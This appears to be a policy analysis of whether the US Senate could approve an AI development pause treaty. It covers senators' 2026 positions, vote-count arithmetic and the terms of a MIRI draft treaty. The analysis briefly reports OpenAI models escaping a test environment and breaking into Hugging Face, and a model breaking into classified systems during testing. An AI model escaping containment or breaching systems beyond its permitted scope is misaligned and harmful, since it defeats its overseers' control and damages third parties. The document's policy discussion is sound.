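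In November 1993 the House approved NAFTA 234–200 and the Senate approved it 61–38, short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. The Disabilities Convention, a treaty, later failed in the Senate by the same count. NAFTA needed only a simple majority in the Senate because Congress had earlier passed a law protecting trade agreements from filibusters. Congress could set up a similar procedure for AI agreements, though the law creating it would normally need 60 senators. A simple majority of senators could also end the filibuster for legislation, but removing the two-thirds requirement for treaties would take a constitutional amendment.

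Another reason to approve an AI pause by an act of Congress is that the pause would probably need new legislation anyway. If it were a treaty, its supporters would need 67 senators to approve it, then a House majority and 60 senators to pass the law enforcing it. A single act could approve and enforce the agreement with a House majority and 60 senators, seven fewer than the treaty would need. Some senators who would support a pause as a treaty might refuse to support it as a law, out of loyalty to the Senate's powers, which would reduce this advantage.

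### Leaving an agreement

Trump has withdrawn the United States from agreements with and without Senate consent. He announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, to which the Senate had consented. In August 2019 he had left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved 93–5, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. In November 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had also approved and which let members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The Senate did not vote on any of these withdrawals.

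The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty. When Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding the question. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Koh argues that Congress should take part in leaving agreements it helped to make, and he applies this even to the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. Presidents of both parties have claimed more freedom to withdraw than Koh would allow.

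Congress may have more control over exit when it approves an agreement by passing a law, because it can write the terms of withdrawal into that law. The 1948 law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization required a year's notice, and when the first Trump administration announced its withdrawal in 2020, it said it would give that notice. The Justice Department advised in 2018 that Trump could leave NAFTA without Congress, but it reasoned that the law approving NAFTA had not restricted withdrawal. A law approving an AI pause could require a vote of both houses before the president withdrew. A president might challenge that requirement as unconstitutional, and even if the courts upheld it, other countries could still leave.

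## Where senators stood on limiting AI in 2026

No treaty or bill to pause AI development reached a Senate vote in 2026. Senators' views are known from their letters, bills and public statements, mostly from September and the weeks after the November election. Senators of both parties supported safety rules for American AI companies. Only Democrats signed the main request for a joint pause with China, and only about a third of them did.

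Senators returned from recess in mid-September to a series of warnings from the AI industry, as The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

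### The letter from 17 Democrats

On September 23, the day before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump that they wanted a formal agreement on how the United States and China develop, test and use advanced AI models. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The signers included Maria Cantwell of Washington, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois.

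Van Hollen and his colleagues pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached nuclear agreements with ways to verify compliance, despite their differences, and called for similar technical work on AI. In passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The senators also wanted human control over autonomous systems, and they did not want talks with China to delay safeguards at home. The pause would have covered only the most powerful models, according to enikos.gr's *Politico*, a Greek summary of Politico's report on the letter.

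The 17 senators who signed this letter asked Trump only to consider a pause, and signing did not commit them to vote for a treaty. Cantwell's press release opens with "guardrails and global standards" rather than the pause. The signers made up 36 percent of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, though some of the 30 who did not sign may have agreed with them.

No Republican signed. The day before, at the UN General Assembly, Trump had rejected the idea of a global body to govern AI, so any Republican who signed would have contradicted him in public. The lack of Republican signatures is therefore weaker evidence of what Republican senators think of a pause than a free vote would be.

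### Bills to ban, test or switch off AI systems

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Democrats, introduced a much stricter proposal on the day of the letter. His bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the terms of the companion bill in the House, which Greg Casar of Texas introduced a day later:

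- It generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the new department would adjust each year.
- Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released.
- The ban would apply to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
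- People who recklessly broke some of these provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders's pause would be a domestic law that could not stop developers in China, so opponents could raise the Byrd-Hagel objection that competitors would escape the limits. But a pause treaty would need a law like this to carry it out.

The bills with Republican sponsors would let companies keep building more capable systems if they met certain safety requirements. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an Energy Department program to test advanced AI and evaluate its risks, including loss of control. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing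 some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He had also opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the company rather than the government would have decided when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting.

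Any one senator can refuse unanimous consent, so the headline of Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) wrongly suggests a decision by the whole chamber. Paul thought the requirement was so broad that it might cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because another study could mean more delay. The two conservative Republicans disagreed about whether Congress knew enough to act, but how the other 98 senators would have voted is unknown from this episode.

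| Proposal | Senate sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump | 17 Democrats | Seek a verified agreement with China and consider a mutual pause |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders | Pause advanced AI at home until safety rules exist, and ban superintelligence |
| Testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate its risks |
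| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a way to shut down advanced models |

### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The bill with the best chance of a vote was unpublished. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was working with them. The draft built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

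Thune's interest mattered because he controlled the floor schedule. He told AP that Congress could "put guardrails around those types of more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead in the AI race. He had called Klobuchar's bill the right approach but was unsure whether it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two sides had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

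Congress was divided over preemption, meaning whether a federal law should override the AI laws that states had already passed. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to preempt state laws. Many Republicans wanted the industry to help set the standard. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves first. Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

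Democrats also disagreed among themselves. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, complained in a letter that the administration's oversight of advanced models was unpredictable (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) calls for a legal framework for evaluating models and argues that clear standards would encourage people to build and use American ones. The five senators wanted rules partly to help American companies compete, which is hard to reconcile with Sanders's plan to stop those companies from training new systems.

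### What Trump rejected and what he agreed with China

Trump dismissed the September warnings, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

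The administration preferred voluntary measures. In August it introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models, and in September Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety audits.

Trump was more willing to talk to China about AI than to restrict the technology. After his September summit with Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Neither arrangement limits what either country may develop. Both are at most political commitments, so Trump did not need the Senate's consent.

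The two presidents went slightly further in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding partly meets the request from Van Hollen's group for human control over autonomous systems, but without a written text neither side has anything to verify.

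Trump also sounded a little more cautious in November. At a summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". He proposed no limits and still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A senator who wanted to stay on good terms with him could therefore support talks with China or warn about particular dangers, but could not easily support an international pause.

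### Senators and competition with China

Senators' views on dealing with China did not split neatly by party. Earlier in 2026, when the administration first planned AI talks with Beijing, Semafor asked three senators about them. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Blumenthal was wary because he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared it would use the talks to steal American technology.

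Lankford was responding to a modest plan. Bessent had described talks about best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", and these would not have slowed American companies. Blumenthal's answer is more relevant to a pause treaty because he was one of the Senate's leading supporters of AI safety rules and still did not see a path to cooperation with China. A count of senators who support safety bills would therefore overstate support for an international agreement.

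After the September summit, senators' views were closer to party lines. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively, while Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Wyden's complaint was mainly about trade. Daines also said it was very important for the United States to keep leading in AI, so his praise for the summit was not support for slowing AI development.

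Senators agreed across party lines on keeping advanced chips from China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the spring to keep them from the Chinese military. His cosponsors were Warren, two other Democrats and two Republicans, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, pressed Trump for tighter chip restrictions around the time Van Hollen was asking for an agreement. In November, a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips strengthened the push to add export limits to the annual defense bill.

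Senator Jim Banks also shows why a Republican might take the risks seriously and still oppose a pause. His office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) presents his May letter to five senior officials as a call for strong oversight of national security risks. But he described the United States as being in an "AI arms race" whose outcome would determine who had military superiority. On that view, safety testing helps the country win, while a pause gives China time to catch up unless inspectors can show that it has stopped too.

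Chip controls could help or hinder a pause. To enforce a treaty limiting computing power, governments would need to know where the most advanced chips are, and enforcing export controls already requires some of that tracking. But China might refuse to join if American law permanently barred it from buying those chips, or it might demand access to them as a condition of joining.

### After the November election

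Democrats won control of both houses of the Congress that begins in January 2027 and named AI as one of their priorities. Their plans were still mostly domestic. John Hickenlooper of Colorado listed independent evaluation of AI models, protection against national security threats and rules to hold companies accountable, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He also proposed a special committee on AI, which Van Hollen backed. A spokeswoman for Schumer promised comprehensive legislation that would also keep America "at the forefront of innovation".

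In September, Thune had attached much the same condition to his support for guardrails. The two leaders disagreed about how much regulation the country needed, but both promised to keep the United States ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a halt.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on December 1. The result does not show what they thought of the September letter, because leadership contests depend on many other things. But it meant that Van Hollen, the Democrat who had asked for a pause, would not set the party's agenda.

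Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, signed the September letter but was also working on a narrower framework. Its six principles include enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Her committee has Sanders's bill, which it would ordinarily have to approve before the full Senate took it up. The article predicts gridlock on many AI proposals because Trump can veto bills, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes.

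Some Republicans showed signs of moving toward limits on AI. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk". In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, but did not name them. That week Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people cannot control. A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, began campaigning for a halt to all frontier AI development, modeling its campaign on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

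The Senate cast one large bipartisan vote on a bill that affects the AI industry. On November 9, it voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators could vote for it to speed up construction or to hold down electricity bills, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI risk.

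### What the polls measured

Polls in 2026 found widespread unease about AI, but the published figures are a poor guide to support for a treaty. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". WPXI's report on the poll gives no sample size or breakdown by party. After the election, Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centers, a voter angry about electricity prices could have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. Neither figure measures support for an international pause among Republicans or Democrats. Even a clear majority of both parties' voters might not be enough to win Senate consent, since the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 despite its popularity.

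### Which positions followed party

Senators divided most clearly by party on the international pause. No Republican joined the request, and the two most powerful Republicans, Trump and Johnson, opposed any government-imposed slowdown. Trump's opposition may explain some of this, since Republican senators in 2026 had nothing to gain from endorsing a pause that their president had rejected and nobody was negotiating.

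On domestic safety rules, the disagreements within each party were about as important as those between the parties. Hawley and Kennedy wanted legal requirements that Paul and Tillis thought premature, and Sanders wanted to stop work that Warner's group wanted to make more predictable. Thune and Klobuchar agreed that AI needs guardrails, but the talks still stalled over what the bill should contain. A treaty would force senators to settle harder questions, including how much American companies must give up and whether foreign inspectors may visit them.

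Republican opposition to a pause might also weaken if Trump changed his mind. Republicans have consistently supported arms control agreements signed by presidents of their own party, and Lankford and Daines welcomed talks with China when Trump's administration led them. The same senators might be much harder to persuade if a Democratic president negotiated a treaty.

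## Counting to 67 for an AI pause treaty

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. From January 2027 their caucus will hold 56 seats and the Republicans 44 (CBS News 2026). If all 100 senators vote on an AI pause treaty and the whole Democratic caucus supports it, the treaty needs 67 − 56 = 11 of the 44 Republicans, a crossover rate of 25 percent.

The new Senate will not receive a treaty from a Democratic president, because Trump's term runs until January 2029. Past crossover rates come from votes under Democratic presidents, so they are a better guide to how a treaty might fare under a Democrat elected in 2028, in a Senate with a similar party split.

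### Past crossover rates applied to three Senates

The table below takes the share of Republican senators who voted for each of five earlier treaties and applies it to three possible Senates. Each entry is the total votes in favor, and the treaty needs 67.

| Republican rate | 56 Democrats, all in favor | 56 Democrats, ten opposed | 50 Democrats, all in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Republicans needed* | *11 of 44 (25%)* | *21 of 44 (48%)* | *17 of 50 (34%)* |
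| Test ban treaty, 1999: 7% | 59 | 49 | 54 |
| Disabilities Convention, 2012: 17% | 63 | 53 | 59 |
| New START, 2010: 31% | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022: 42% | 74 | 64 | 71 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997: 53% | 79 | 69 | 76 |

These totals are illustrations rather than forecasts, because each rate comes from one vote on one treaty, and most of those treaties required much less of the country than an AI pause would. The rates also depend on whether absent senators are counted. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* lists separately the three Republicans who missed the New START vote, and leaving them out would raise the Republican rate from 31 to 33 percent.

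If all 56 Democrats voted for the treaty, Republican support at the New START rate would be enough, with three votes to spare. If ten of them voted against it, even the Kigali rate would leave it three votes short. A Democratic defection hurts the treaty more than the loss of a Democratic seat, because a defection removes a whole vote, while a new Republican senator might still support the treaty. In a 50–50 Senate with ten Democrats opposed, the treaty would need 27 of the 50 Republicans, or 54 percent, a larger share than any treaty in the table received.

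Ten defections would not be surprising. Only 17 Democrats asked Trump in September 2026 to consider a pause, and 14 Democrats were original sponsors of the Byrd-Hagel resolution in 1997. Eight of the nine Democrats who gained seats in November will represent states that Trump carried in 2024. One of them, Mary Peltola of Alaska, presented herself as an independent-minded Democrat, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). That is not direct evidence of her view of AI, but it makes it harder to assume a unanimous caucus.

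### Few of the earlier supporters remain

Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be in the Senate in January 2027. Susan Collins of Maine, the only other one still serving, lost her seat in November and conceded, according to The Indian Express (2026). Six Republicans who voted against the treaty are still in the Senate: John Barrasso, Mike Crapo, Chuck Grassley, James Risch, John Thune and Roger Wicker.

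More of the Kigali supporters remain, based on a comparison of the roll call in the Congressional Record with the new membership. Eight of the 21 are left: John Boozman, Shelley Moore Capito, Grassley, John Kennedy, Jerry Moran, Murkowski, Wicker and Todd Young. If all eight joined 56 Democrats, an AI pause treaty would have 64 votes, three short of the 67 needed. Grassley and Wicker opposed New START but supported Kigali, so a senator's vote on one treaty does not reliably predict their vote on another.

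The Democratic gains also removed some of the Republicans most likely to cross over. In 2022, Republicans who voted for Kigali held six of the nine seats that Democrats have now won. The Democrats in those seats are more reliable votes for a Democratic president's treaty, but the remaining Republicans are probably less willing to cross over than the party was in 2022. The Kigali rate may also be too high because Thune, who opposed that treaty, has since replaced Mitch McConnell, who supported it, as Republican leader.

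### What a pause treaty would require

Nobody was negotiating a pause in 2026, so the best guide to its possible terms is the drafts by its supporters. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival.

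The draft measures AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that computer chips perform. It measures groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Subject | Main terms of the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each training run in writing, on site. |
| Existing models | Companies may keep running them but may not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. |
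| Chips | Governments must place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and register it within 120 days. |
| Research | A ban or close supervision for work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and for the design of better AI chips. |
| Inspections | Continuous monitoring of declared facilities, and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year. |
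| Control | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, each with a veto. |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. |

The draft limits new training to 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which Bernie Sanders's proposed domestic pause would start. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid a company to train it again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict the scale at which a new system becomes dangerous.

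They set the chip limit so that small users would rarely notice it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would therefore need roughly

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or a week,

to reach the level at which inspectors become involved, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

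The restrictions on research would be new to arms control on this scale, but without them a limit on computing power would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take nine times as much computation to train today.

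Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. Governments could negotiate a much milder pause than this draft, but it would do less to stop the development that supporters of a pause fear.

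### Equal limits for China

Byrd's main objection to Kyoto would not apply to the MIRI draft, which sets the same training limits for China and the United States on the same schedule. The Senate's 96–0 vote in 2022 on China's status shows how much senators care about whether China is held to the same terms.

A treaty with equal limits can still require some countries to give up more than others. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company was about six months behind the American frontier. A senator who sees AI as an arms race could object to giving up the chance to extend that lead. He might also conclude that a freeze would protect the lead if China complied, since American companies could keep using their best existing models while Chinese companies could not train better ones. The Chinese government could likewise conclude that a freeze would favor the United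 States, and refuse to join or ask for American chips or models in return.

The rules for inspecting suspected sites would be a more serious problem in the Senate. An inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so China could veto an inspection of its own territory. It could also object to individual inspectors. Under New START, each country had a yearly quota of inspections and did not need the other's approval for each one. If negotiators removed the veto from the draft, China could demand inspections of American sites that the United States wanted to refuse. The Senate would probably want AI laboratories to have at least the protection of a search warrant, as it did for chemical sites in 1997.

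### Could inspectors find a hidden training run?

Supporters of a pause have a good case that governments could monitor the largest projects. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion in June 2026 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centers use as much power as a small city, and satellites can see them.

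Smaller data centers are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Remote monitoring through the chips themselves could help, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take two to five years to develop.

On the draft's own assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a hundred times larger. A country could therefore break the limit in secret quite easily, but it would need a much larger and more visible project to get far beyond it.

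Cohen and Shelton made a similar argument for the test ban in 1999, saying that a nuclear test too small to detect would not matter militarily. The argument is weaker for AI, because better algorithms make small training runs more valuable. If efficiency continued to triple each year, after four years the hidden 12-day run would achieve as much as a run 81 times its size does today. Verifying the training limit thus depends on the research ban, which is harder to verify because a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method without building anything that a satellite could see.

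The Senate would probably ask the president to certify that compliance with the treaty can be monitored. One condition on New START, printed in the Congressional Record, required the president to certify every year that American intelligence and the treaty's inspections together could monitor Russian compliance effectively and give timely warning of any preparation to exceed the limits. A president could more easily certify this for large Chinese data centers than for research. If opponents added a condition requiring confidence in detecting every banned experiment, the president could be unable to meet it, as the Clinton administration said it was with the one-ton standard in the chemical weapons debate.

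### Powers the Senate would want to keep

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, and the amendment would take effect at once. An American president and the Chinese government could therefore rewrite the treaty without asking the Senate. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also change the numerical limits immediately, for up to 30 days.

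Senators have resisted much smaller transfers of power. Another condition on New START told the president to consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before any meeting with Russia about certain changes to the treaty. The consultation was meant to determine whether a change was an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. A similar condition would probably satisfy many senators, but it could delay changes that Scher and colleagues want made quickly because the technology moves fast. The Senate could reduce the conflict by consenting in advance to tighter limits within a stated range.

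Senators would find the draft's article on "protective actions" harder to accept. It permits members to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb a facility if they have credible evidence that someone is using it to build superintelligence. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. An opponent could tell voters that the United States had agreed in advance to tolerate a Chinese strike on an American data center. But the Executive Council would review such actions, and members would have no duty to use force like the duty to defend League members that Lodge attacked in 1919. Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave the subject unstated, and an American negotiator would have good reason to do so.

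The research ban would also raise free speech questions. The Atomic Energy Act already makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovers it. The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether it is constitutional.

### The armed forces and the companies

Every arms control treaty that has won a contested Senate vote since 1963 had the support of the country's military leaders, and the comprehensive test ban failed even with it. Earlier treaties mostly let the armed forces keep what they valued, but an AI pause would limit a technology that many officers expect to need. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive military sites, but it would still require some proof that nobody was using those sites for banned training.

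Miotti reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, who endorsed New START as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also joined. These names are useful for a campaign, but Mullen had long been retired, and senators in 1963 and 2010 listened to the officers who would have to operate under the treaty.

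Those officers could draw either conclusion from the events of 2026. According to Miotti, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had taken only hours to break into almost all of the classified government systems it was tested on. A general might decide that all countries should stop building such models, or that the United States must stay ahead of everyone else building them.

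Industry support looks equally uncertain. The Montreal Protocol and Kigali passed with the help of manufacturers that already had substitutes to sell. AI companies would have no substitute for more capable models. The MIRI draft would let them keep running existing models and make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so they would retain some of their business. Chip designers might lose more, since the draft forbids work on faster AI chips and allows limits on annual production.

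Several company leaders said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, which is less than a halt. Their interests could change if Congress restricted them first. An AI company already under an American limit would want China under one too, much as American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals preferred international limits to purely domestic ones.

### What a president could offer, and how long it would take

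To win Senate votes for arms control, presidents have usually offered money or weapons programs that the treaty did not restrict. For an AI pause, a president could offer funds for cyber defense, chip monitoring and safety research, or new data centers in doubtful senators' states to run existing models. The president could also compensate owners whose chips the government had to move or shut down.

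The most effective side payments of the past would be hard to repeat for an AI pause. Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and ready to resume atmospheric testing. The equivalent for AI would be to keep research teams and chips ready to restart training at short notice. This would reassure many senators, but it would shorten the time a country needed to break out of the pause, which the draft tries to lengthen. Obama's promise to modernize the arsenal worked because New START allowed modernization, but a pause would often forbid the AI equivalent, which is more spending on advanced military AI.

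Delay would also do more harm than it did with nuclear treaties. The Senate took more than eight months to approve New START after it was signed, and a nuclear warhead does not become much more powerful in that time. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, eight months would roughly double what companies could achieve within a fixed limit on computation. Supporters would therefore want a quick vote, but senators could then complain of being rushed, as they did in 1999 and 2010. Governments could agree to a short, informal halt while the Senate considered the treaty, though a president would need existing legal powers or the companies' cooperation to carry it out.

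On these comparisons, an AI pause resembles the test ban more than it does New START or Kigali. It would remove an option that the armed forces might want and depend on verification that experts dispute, and it has no settled support from industry. Its main advantage over Kyoto is that it would bind China equally. The 31 and 42 percent rates in the table are therefore probably optimistic for a strict pause under a Democratic president, at least unless Republican opinion changes.

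### Would polarization sink a pause?

Polarization makes a treaty easy to block. Thirty-four senators are enough, and the Republicans will have 44 in January, so their leaders could lose ten members and still defeat a treaty that every Democrat supported. Few Republicans will want to cast the eleventh vote that would secure the Senate's consent, since a senator who breaks ranks may face a primary challenge, as Lugar did in 2012.

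A president who opposes a treaty can stop it even more easily, by never submitting it to the Senate. The Kigali Amendment did not reach the Senate until Trump had left office. If the White House keeps switching parties, one president may sign a pause and the next may shelve it or withdraw. China would know this before it agreed to shut down its own projects.

A reasonable counterargument is that one party's firm commitment could make up for a good deal of opposition in the other, because the two-thirds requirement applies to the total vote, however it is split between the parties. If Democrats and Republicans supported a pause at the same rate, about 67 percent of each party would have to vote for it, including 29 or 30 of the 44 Republicans. If all the Democrats supported it, 11 Republicans would be enough.

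The commitment helps only if it does not drive away too many Republicans. Suppose that a loosely backed treaty would win 46 Democrats and 18 Republicans, the Kigali rate. It would fail with 64 votes. If Democratic leaders then made the pause a party cause and won over their ten doubters, they could afford to lose seven of the 18 Republicans:

56 + 11 = 67

If they lost eight, the treaty would fail again. Both outcomes have precedents. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START even though Democrats were united behind it, but after Democrats campaigned for a vote on the test ban, the Senate rejected it nearly along party lines.

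Democrats could use their new majority before any treaty exists. They will control the Foreign Relations Committee, so they can hold hearings on verification and question military leaders, which nobody did for the test ban until days before the vote. They could also propose a resolution setting out the terms the Senate would accept, as Byrd and Hagel did in 1997. A resolution with many Republican sponsors would signal to American and Chinese negotiators that a treaty had a chance. One with only Democratic sponsors would signal the opposite, and might fix the parties' positions before Republicans had thought much about the subject.

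Whether Republican leaders treat a pause as a question of party loyalty therefore matters more than whether Democrats do. In 1997 Lott let Republicans vote as they chose on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and more than half voted yes. In 2026 Republican senators disagreed about AI safety rules, so their position on a pause may not yet be settled.

### A treaty from a Republican president

The count changes if a Republican president signs the treaty. Between 1972 and 1993, Republican presidents' major arms control agreements won the support of, on average, 95 percent of the Republican senators who voted. At that rate, 42 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate would vote yes, and the president would need only 25 of the 56 Democrats. If all 17 Democrats who signed the September letter voted yes, the president would need eight more.

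Trump could also lose many Republicans and still reach 67 votes. If only half of Senate Republicans followed him, he would have 22 of their votes and would need 45 Democrats, or 80 percent of their caucus. Democrats have backed nearly every arms control agreement since 1963, whichever party's president signed it. They might be more suspicious of one that Trump had made with Xi Jinping, especially if it came with concessions on trade or chips. But they would find it awkward to reject a verified pause that some of their own members had asked him to seek.

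Kreps and colleagues argue that senators doubt a hawk's agreements less. If they are right, a Republican president might also win trust more easily. Trump has promoted American AI and opposed restrictions on it, so he could get some of this benefit. Bannon's support for a prohibition suggests that a few of Trump's allies would defend one.

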